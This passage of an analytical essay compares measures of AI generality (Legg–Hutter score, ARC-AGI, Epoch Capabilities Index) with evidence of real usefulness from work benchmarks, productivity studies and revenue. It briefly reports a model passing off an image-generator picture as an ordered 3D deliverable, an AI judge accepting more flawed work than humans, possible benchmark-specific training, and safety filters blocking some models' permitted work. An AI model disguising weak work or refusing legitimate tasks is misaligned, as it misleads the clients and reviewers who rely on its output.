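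The tasks are hard to keep new once the format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the release of ARC-AGI-3 and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Chollet's formula would account for such training through a larger *E*, but the ARC-AGI-3 score can't, because it counts only the actions a model takes during the test.

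ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments. The tests are meant to find what AI still lacks, so a top score on one shows only that a particular gap has closed. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a model would also have to pass tests that nobody has designed yet. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) reports that the results leave open whether Astra meets that definition.

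### Adding human weight to the universal prior

Games and puzzles replace the universal set of environments with a much smaller one. Genewein and colleagues discuss ways to keep more of the original theory. Their definition of artificial superintelligence already uses a human standard, since it requires superhuman performance at virtually all tasks "of human interest and activity". The Legg–Hutter score is theoretical background for that definition, and they say they don't use it literally.

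The simplest option is to give zero weight to every task outside human interest. As they warn, this would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. The one-line proof that AIXI has the highest score would still work for the smaller set of tasks, but the highest scorer would be an agent whose prior covers only that set, and it could beat ordinary AIXI. The new agent would have no guarantees in situations outside the set. For example, a set drawn up in 1980 might have left out e-mail scams, and the agent could then never have come to believe that they existed. Genewein and colleagues say that restricting the set means making strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly.

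The softer option keeps every environment and moves some of the weight. If *h* is a distribution over environments that matter to people, and α is the share of the weight that it receives, the new weights could be

$$w(\mu) := (1-\alpha)\,2^{-K(\mu)} + \alpha\,h(\mu)$$

If α is 0.5 and *h* gives chess one part in a thousand, chess has a weight of 0.0005 instead of 2<sup>−300</sup>. If AIXI used these weights as its prior, it would initially treat chess as about a billion times as likely as the 40-bit rival that it earlier needed 37 of the opponent's moves to reject. Every other environment would keep at least half of its weight, so a pure predictor would lose at most one extra bit in total. Even a very small α can change some rankings. If *h* gave all its weight to chess, Deep Blue would overtake the learner in the opening example once α exceeded about 10<sup>−8</sup>.

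These weights would also penalise an agent that acts like AIXI until it meets people and then stops, because environments with people would have up to half the weight.

Soft weights, however, bring back the danger of the dogmatic prior, which is also a mixture of chosen environments and the universal prior. If the environments in *h* all punished any departure from an office routine, AIXI might never discover that a departure was harmless. So *h* has to correctly represent what happens when the agent does something unusual, as well as which tasks people care about.

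Changing the reference machine has much the same effect. A programming language with short commands for offices, kitchens and conversations would give more weight to environments that contain them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that some reference machine could approximately reproduce even the Darwin–Wallace distribution, but that finding it would take as much work as defining the distribution directly. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

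Their suggested remedy is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a predictor on it. Training on data *D* would ideally change the weights to

$$w(\mu \mid D) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)}\,P_{\mu}(D)$$

where *P<sub>μ</sub>(D)* is the probability that environment μ gives to the data. This is the most practical option, because nobody has to write out a distribution over everything that matters to people. It assumes that the data cover the situations in which people will use the agent. People write a great deal about some parts of life and very little about others, and records of what people did don't always show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

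### Who chooses the weights

None of these proposals has objectively correct weights. In *AI GameStore*, app store customers choose them indirectly through their downloads and ratings. Chollet and his colleagues decide which puzzles belong in ARC-AGI, and a company that trains a model decides which sources are interesting. Users of Goertzel's formula choose their own weights. Universal weights are no more neutral, because somebody has to choose the reference machine, but they don't deliberately favour one group of people over another.

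Averaging everybody's weights can produce a misleading ranking for those with unusual needs, even if everybody has an equal say. Suppose we average the weights of 999 households and IBM, using the opening table. Chess then gets 10.08 per cent of the weight and mail the rest, so Deep Blue scores 0.10 and the learner 0.54. If IBM had relied on this ranking in 1997, it would have chosen the weaker chess player to face Kasparov. Deep Blue would come first only if IBM had more than about 34 per cent of the influence, which might happen if influence depended on how much each party was willing to spend. Patients with a rare disease also have unusual needs, but they usually have less money than IBM to spend on influence.

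People's interests also change. Genewein and colleagues refer to tasks of "current and future" human interest, but nobody can list the future ones, and new machines will partly determine what they are. A fixed set of weights will gradually become outdated, but updating the weights with every change would make scores from different years impossible to compare.

A person's own weights don't measure usefulness to her, even though they are the obvious choice when her interests are stable. The household in the example gives mail nine tenths of the weight, and the learner ranks first because it scores 0.6 on mail. But if the household's members already score 0.95 sorting their own mail, handing the job to the learner would make them worse off.

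## Language models: broad capability scores and useful work

People pay for language models and use them at work, so researchers can measure their usefulness more directly than that of AIXI or a learner in a button game. Their generality is harder to measure. Nobody has computed a Legg–Hutter score for a language model, so averages over many benchmarks serve as a loose substitute. People wrote these benchmarks, mostly as fixed tasks with known answers, so they have more in common with the measures weighted toward human life than with a sample of random programs. This case can therefore show whether models that do better across a broad range of tests also help people more, but it can't confirm or refute anything about the Legg–Hutter score itself.

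### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because few models have scores on every test and many older tests have become too easy to separate new models. The research organisation Epoch AI instead uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to its *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as stitching benchmarks together. Suppose models A and B score 60 and 90 per cent on an easy test, and models B and C score 20 and 50 per cent on a hard one. C has no score on the easy test, but B's results link the two tests, so C ranks above A.

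Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model *m* a capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The expected score is

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers at once from published results, without using release dates or computing power. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

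The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ECI. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML.

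Epoch AI's published value for the best model rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By the formula, a model at 167 should score about 99 per cent on ARC-AGI and 85 per cent on WeirdML.

It is harder to say how much more capable a model is when it scores 17 points higher. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ; on both scales, the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions. Another post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, objects to placing people and models on a single scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It fits four separate abilities instead.

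The more important limit for usefulness is that the formula doesn't account for how much anyone wants a task done. A benchmark affects a model's ECI through its difficulty and slope, whether its tasks involve solving puzzles or processing invoices.

### Tests made from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025, compares a model's work with a professional's. It covers 44 occupations, mostly done on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared the results for 220 of the tasks without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour.

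GPT-4o won or tied in 13.7 per cent of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, reached 47.6 per cent. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026. OpenAI now has an internal successor to the benchmark, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra on this successor by 6.2 points, according to OpenAI's own figures.

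The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is much harder. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, such as a product animation or a redesigned engagement ring. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An agent succeeds on a project if at least two of three evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

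*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Better software around the models accounts for some of the increase. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, and a separate critic agent sends poor work back for revision.

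A success rate of 15.8 per cent may not save a client money. Suppose she gives every project to Fable 5 and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If freelancers charge as much on average for the projects it completes as for the others, she avoids an average of 0.158 × $633, or $100, in fees per project. The test allows Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. It spends less than that on most projects, but she also has to inspect every result, including the 84 per cent she will reject.

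In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which places agents in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance exercise in which they have to find the facts of a private equity deal among about 2,000 files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives its average cost as $51.41 per task, compared with $16.29 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which completed 10.9 per cent. This is about $430 per completed task for Opus 5.5 and $150 for Carbon, so Carbon is the better buy for anyone who can tell which tasks it has completed.

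### Developers and firms

Tests of finished work leave out what happens when people use a model over months. Most of the evidence on this comes from software developers, and the results vary widely. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside controlled experiments in which developers completed isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster.

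He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that have passed review. Using records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI. To account for general trends, they also compared these developers with others at the company whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

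Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and rose further with use. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, output per person was nearly double. Pull requests became larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on how much AI its engineers could use. The gains were concentrated in newer code, with almost none in old code. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

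He and colleagues could not distinguish the gains from three successive generations of models, although two of those generations seemed at the time to be large advances in writing code. If only capability mattered, each release should have produced a visible jump. However, the usage logs don't record which model a developer used, so the researchers could have missed a real difference.

More code does not necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The two increases could differ this much if, for example, coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total time would then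 fall to 77 per cent of what it was (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), allowing 30 per cent more releases.

The effect on profits is even weaker. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. A firm can benefit from AI without earning higher profits, for instance if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers, but its managers would then have trouble telling whether AI had helped.

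### What people pay

Buyers' spending on language models is evidence of usefulness that doesn't depend on a test designer. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeded $65 billion. Neither figure is audited, and annualised revenue is a projection for a whole year from a shorter period's revenue.

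Even accurate revenue figures would measure usefulness poorly. A customer who keeps paying for a model presumably expects it to be worth at least its price, but a company may also buy one to experiment with it or because its competitors have. Price cuts can also reduce revenue while benefiting customers. OpenAI charges 20 per cent less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. If customers used the same amount at the lower price, they would be better off while OpenAI earned less.

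Consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, is closer to usefulness as this reference defines it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the annual surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion by early 2026. The estimate doesn't separate value due to more capable models from value due to more people using them.

Clients also post fewer simple jobs for freelancers. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. Upwork's managers said that AI was affecting contracts of $500 or less. In 2025, writing postings had fallen by 32 per cent and translation postings by 20 per cent. The steeper drop in simple work suggests that many clients now do it themselves with a model, although the overall market might have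 shrunk for other reasons.

This seems to conflict with the low success rates on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects also come from Upwork. Brand and Burnham explain that the index favours multimedia work because evaluators must be able to judge the results by eye or ear. It therefore includes little of the routine writing and translation for which demand has fallen, and may underestimate how useful models are to ordinary clients.

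### Why capability doesn't translate directly

A rough calculation shows how a model can improve for years before it becomes useful for a task. Suppose a professional needs *H* hours to do the task herself and *r* hours to check the model's attempt, which is good enough with probability *p*. If it isn't, she does the whole task herself. On average she saves

$$pH - r$$

hours. Take *H* as seven hours, the GDPval average, and *r* as one hour, roughly what a GDPval comparison takes. She then breaks even at *p* = 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. If a win or a tie counts as good enough, GPT-4o, at 13.7 per cent, would have cost her a couple of minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.1 would have saved her 2.3 hours and GPT-5.2 Pro 4.2 hours. A person who can choose not to use a model gets nothing from improvements below the break-even point, and nearly the full benefit of every improvement above it.

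The same model can be useless for a shorter task. If a person could do the work in 30 minutes and needs 25 to check the model's output, then at a success rate of 74 per cent they lose about three minutes on average by using it.

The calculation assumes that she notices every error, but checking is often the hard part. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the client had ordered was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to find this out. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent.

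Reviewing became the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers had to undo changes about as often as before, so the lighter review hadn't yet caused visible damage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review, which makes *r* zero but leaves any errors for somebody else to find.

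Reliability affects how much checking a user has to do. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test about real spreadsheets and reports. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5 and 91 per cent. It would be 91 per cent if every question were equally hard for the model, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. A user would then have to check every answer, since any of them could be wrong. The average would be 62.5 per cent if the model always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, and a user could then learn when to trust it.

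Missing context lowers *p* itself. GDPval puts everything the model needs into the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that, in the early results, models seemed weaker in occupations that require inferring what a client wants but has not said. In GDPx, agents have to look for the context, which probably explains some of the difference between 74 per cent on GDPval and 12 per cent on GDPx, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

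Much of what people do at work appears in neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index. GDPval excludes physical work, proprietary software and communication between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that a model with top scores would speed up parts of many jobs without replacing whole ones, and that workers would spend more time delegating and checking.

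Adoption takes time even when a model is good enough. The developers in He and colleagues' study needed about nine months of use to double their output. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because organisations had to change how they worked.

### The utility problem

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) wrote that AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but "the world hasn't changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP." He called this the utility problem and considered it the most important problem in AI. In his view, making models more intelligent had generally made them more useful while their intelligence was low, but higher scores on the usual tests no longer guaranteed greater usefulness.

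Yao blamed the way researchers test models. In tests, an AI agent usually gets a task, works alone and receives a score, but a customer service agent has to talk with the customer throughout. Tests also treat tasks as independent, so a model that solves 500 problems in the same codebase doesn't get better as it goes, while an engineer at Google does as she becomes familiar with the code.

Tests have since moved closer to paid work, and the money and freelance data suggest that models have become much more useful. But Yao's criticisms still apply to most of the tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent one brief and grade one set of results, and neither measures whether the agent improves from one project to the next. A study by He and colleagues did find improvement with experience, but it measured developers who were using AI, so the people may have done most of the learning.

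OpenAI based its newer test of everyday tasks on what people want. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people, and around 100 users wrote the tasks and the standards for judging them. The tasks include planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and some require the model to use earlier conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Yao asked for this kind of test, though OpenAI, which sells the models, both designed and ran it.

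### One quantity or two

The direction of all these results gives some support to the view that generality predicts usefulness after a delay. As the ECI of the best models rose, so did their scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's everyday tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once. If models improved by sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, a general score would be a much worse guide to what they could do for people next.

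Widely different scores on work tests are consistent with this view. In February 2026, the top scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. On a scale like the ECI's, a single capability can produce both scores if one test is much harder. If both tests had a slope of 0.1, their difficulties would be about 42 points apart. The break-even calculation also explains why the benefits would arrive late.

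Reversals in rank are better evidence that capability and usefulness are separate quantities. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44 per cent of direct comparisons. Yet Astra did better than Sol on tests of business workflows and professional documents. It took 24 turns on the GDPval tasks, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have been able to do the work but stopped too early. GPT-6 Astra ranks third overall on GDPx, but first without three fields in which safety filters blocked some models' work. Both cases show that a user can get less from a model than it is capable of, but neither shows that capability is irrelevant.

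The evidence so far fits the delayed connection better, at least for models that companies sell. Companies choose training data and rewards with customers in mind, and they use work tests to improve their models, so the same effort can raise both the ECI and usefulness. A correlation among such models therefore doesn't show that breadth alone makes an agent useful, and it may not hold for agents that aren't developed for customers, such as the one that acts as AIXI until it meets people.

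Brand and Burnham expect progress on work tests to accompany real usefulness, but they don't measure the connection. Researchers could start by comparing the success rates of the 15 agents on the Remote Labor Index leaderboard with the ECI of the models behind them. This would be weak evidence, because newer models tend to score higher on everything and often come with better software. Researchers should at least compare models released at about the same time.

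A randomised trial would be more informative. A company could randomly assign its employees models with different ECI values, keep the software and training the same, and follow them for a year. It would record how much acceptable work they finished per hour, counting time spent on review and later corrections, and subtract the price of the model. If the ECI predicted these gains in kinds of work that its benchmarks don't cover, generality would be a good guide to usefulness. If employees with a model ten points higher gained nothing extra even after months of practice, while better context or faster review helped them a lot, a buyer would have little reason to choose a model by its general score.

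## Whether a definition of intelligence should answer for usefulness

A trial like this could show that a general score is a poor guide for buyers. That would count against the definition behind the score only if a definition of intelligence has to predict how useful a system is to people, and researchers disagree about whether it does. The score might also be a poor guide because usefulness depends on the person, the price and the alternatives.

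### The comparison with randomness

Legg and Hutter expect some readers to object that a good definition should make intelligence easy to measure. They answer by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s Martin-Löf random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited number of statistical tests. If those tests were the definition, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all and so counted as random. For example, writing out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives a sequence in which every short pattern eventually turns up about as often as in coin tosses, yet a few lines of code can generate it. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should look for better tests and keep the definition.

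They still appeal to usefulness in their argument. They call their measure "inherently meaningful" because an agent with a high score would do well in most simple and moderately complex environments, and would therefore be a powerful and flexible technology with "many potential uses". They also object to a rival proposal to define machine intelligence by success on human psychological tests, because a collection of special-purpose programs might get a respectable IQ score and be "next to useless" at anything else.

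The comparison and the claim about uses are compatible, since things can be useful even if their definition doesn't mention uses. But the definition of randomness gives a firmer guarantee of usefulness. A single detectable regularity disqualifies a sequence, so anyone who needs a sequence without a particular regularity can rely on a random one. The Legg–Hutter score is a sum, and success in some environments can make up for failure in others, so an agent that stops whenever it meets people might still score close to the maximum. It is reasonable to expect "many potential uses" from the high-scoring agents that somebody would actually build, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

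A random sequence can still be useless. If we put a million zeros in front of one, the result is random in Martin-Löf's sense, because his definition concerns the whole infinite sequence. A casino that used the first million digits to run its games would be ruined. Nobody concludes from this that the definition of randomness is wrong, only that the casino needed something else. Legg and Hutter could defend their measure in the same way if an agent scored highly on it but helped nobody. But then they could no longer count "many potential uses" in its favour.

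Usefulness could still help validate a measure without being part of its meaning. IQ scores predict academic success, but Legg and Hutter treat whether the tests measure intelligence as a separate question. They also show how badly the wrong standard of success could mislead. If success meant number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

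In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025, revised 2026) welcome tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but they reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They argue that people differ enormously in what they call simple, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. If they are right, there is no good reason to give chess almost no weight.

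Dominitz and Manski illustrate the danger of convenient assumptions with election polls. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4 per cent. The simplest assumption is that people who didn't respond had the same preferences as those who did. Without any assumption, the poll shows only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent, and polling more people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. Dominitz and Manski recommend weaker, more believable assumptions, such as a limit on how far respondents and nonrespondents differ, even though the answer is then a range.

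There is still a good case for Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise once people agree on a reference machine, so any vagueness lies mainly in the choice of machine. Some bias against complexity is also unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight.

The best argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski themselves quote a 2025 paper by Sterkenburg that defends Occam's razor in this way, as a means to successful learning. A standard argument of this kind counts hypotheses. There are fewer than 2<sup>21</sup> programs of up to 20 bits. A program that is wrong at least a tenth of the time has at most a 0.9<sup>200</sup> chance of getting 200 independent examples right, so the chance that any such short program fits them all by luck is at most

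$$2^{21} \times 0.9^{200} \approx 0.0015$$

With programs of up to 100 bits, there are so many candidates that the same calculation gives no guarantee. A learner can therefore trust a short program that fits the examples more than a long one, even if the truth is complicated.

This argument justifies preferring simple hypotheses while learning. Hibbard's objection still applies to the score, because the score's environments are tasks, not explanations. The argument also requires future cases to come from the same source as the examples, and this condition fails when most people don't answer a poll. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has a similar problem, because it never observes what would follow from the actions it avoids. The economists' objection is therefore strongest where an agent's own choices determine what it observes.

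The maximin and minimax-regret rules are ways of making decisions without probabilities. Maximin judges an option by its worst outcome, and minimax regret judges it by its largest shortfall from the best possible option. Neither can rank agents across all computable environments. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst outcome. Other environments give a full reward of 1 only after one particular sequence of 20 left and right moves. For any agent, there is at least one such sequence that it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making, so in that environment it falls short by at least 0.999999. Longer sequences bring every agent's shortfall as close to 1 as one likes, so regret doesn't distinguish agents either.

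Both rules need a shorter list of possible environments. Dominitz and Manski regard the ability to draw up a realistic list as central to intelligence, though they admit that "realistic" is itself vague. They also point out that decision theory takes a person's preferences as given. Better weights on environments would therefore not settle whose goals the agent should serve.

### Proposals for a different concept

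The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks researchers need a different definition. According to SciPod, he distinguishes a dictionary definition, which summarises how people already use a word, from a working definition, which proposes a use. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019), he argues that a working definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

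None of these criteria concerns whether the things that fit the definition help anybody. Fruitfulness comes closest, but it is about what researchers gain from the definition. The Legg–Hutter score has a short formula and has led to much research. It does worse at drawing a sharp boundary, because it places every agent, even one that acts at random, on a continuous scale.

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." AIXI doesn't qualify, because it has unlimited computing. The definition removes one way for a supremely intelligent agent to be useless, but others remain. For example, an agent may adapt very well with few resources but pursue a goal its owner doesn't want. A tool can also be useful without being intelligent in Wang's sense, such as a pocket calculator, which has all the knowledge and memory its sums require.

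*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role in the definition. This would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts, but someone would still have to say which tasks count. In a technical report with the same title as his article, Wang accepts that the existing working definitions are incompatible and that each has its own theoretical and practical value, so it is hard to fault one definition for not serving the purpose of another.

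Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in December 2025 and called general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve (Fast Company, 2025). *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, in The Decoder, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

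Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people have neither kind of intelligence, because finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny share of possible problems.

Simple counting supports them. Among all the rules that give a yes or no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts, a typical one takes 2<sup>60</sup> bits to store, or about 144,000 terabytes, which is almost certainly more than a brain can hold. But nearly all of these rules are tables with no pattern that nobody wants to learn, so we can learn little about useful problems from the count. Hassabis's claim doesn't settle the question of usefulness either, because nobody has unlimited time.

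Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal for the field. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They observe that people are quite useful without being general, and conclude that AI needn't be general to be useful, which fits Deep Blue.

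One objection to the Legg–Hutter definition is that it is "not feasible", because an agent with finite energy can't become strong at infinitely many tasks. But the score is a scale for comparing agents, not a target they must reach. We can compare two programs even if neither reaches AIXI's score, just as we can test a finite sequence for randomness without producing an infinite random one. An agent also doesn't need separate energy for each task, since one learning method can serve many. The complaint that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability is only partly fair, since Legg and Hutter note that their measure does test how quickly an agent learns from past data.

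The case for specialisation is stronger when the aim is the best possible result on one task. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a system built to predict protein structures, and doubt that a machine that also folded laundry could match it. But somebody with 20 small tasks might be better off with one adequate assistant than 20 specialists. Recent general-purpose models have also done well at very different kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better than earlier models on both unfamiliar puzzle games and a test of everyday tasks.

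Learning speed is an imperfect guide to usefulness too. Suppose one program learns to read X-rays in a day and stays mediocre, while another takes a month and then misses far fewer tumours. A hospital that will use the program for years should choose the slow learner.

The phrase about utility is meant to exclude endless useless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as options, and consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. But the choice determines which systems count as useful and to whom, even if it may not affect how researchers should build AI.

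LeCun and Hassabis may disagree more about terminology than about what to build. In January, Hassabis said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and one of the gaps he listed in current systems was in how they learn (Fortune, 2026).

### Why usefulness has no single ranking

Suppose a translator and a bookkeeper both have letters to translate, accounts to keep and appointments to arrange. Perfect work on any of these tasks is worth $100 a month to either of them, and poorer work is worth proportionally less. Each can do a task herself or give it to an agent. Two agents are on sale at $20 a month each, and the table shows the quality of everyone's work on a scale from 0 to 1:

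| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Translator | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Accounts | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Appointments | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The translator does the translating herself. Agent A improves her accounts by $10 and her appointments by $20, so after its price it is worth $10 a month to her. Agent B improves them by $50 and $20, so it is worth $50. The bookkeeper does the accounts herself. Agent A is worth $60 a month to her, mostly because of its translations, and agent B is worth $30. The two women rank the agents in opposite orders even though they want the same things. Agent B has the higher average quality, 0.73 against 0.70, but the bookkeeper would be $30 a month worse off if she chose by that average.

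The rankings can also change even if the agents don't. If agent A's price rose to $55, it would be worth only $25 to the bookkeeper, and she too would prefer B. If someone released a free translation program with a quality of 0.90, both agents would help her only with appointments, and at $20 neither would be worth anything to her.

Adding up each agent's value to everyone in a group ranks the agents only for that group. At the original prices, agent B is worth $80 in total to the two women and agent A is worth $70. If a second bookkeeper with the same abilities joined them, A would lead by $130 to $110.

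If a definition of intelligence had to match usefulness, a price rise would make Agent A less intelligent than B, and the release of the free program would make both less intelligent. This is a strong reason to keep usefulness out of the definition, much as Russell distinguishes intelligent machines from beneficial ones.

Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson on a similar difficulty in decision theory: "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting." But they report near consensus on one rule, which is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. The same reasoning gives an exception for agents. Let *q* be the quality of agent π's work on task *t*, *b* the quality that person *i* can get without it, *v* what perfect work is worth to her and *c* the agent's cost. Its usefulness to her is then

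$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_t v_{i,t}\,\max(0,\; q_{\pi,t} - b_{i,t}) \;-\; c_\pi$$

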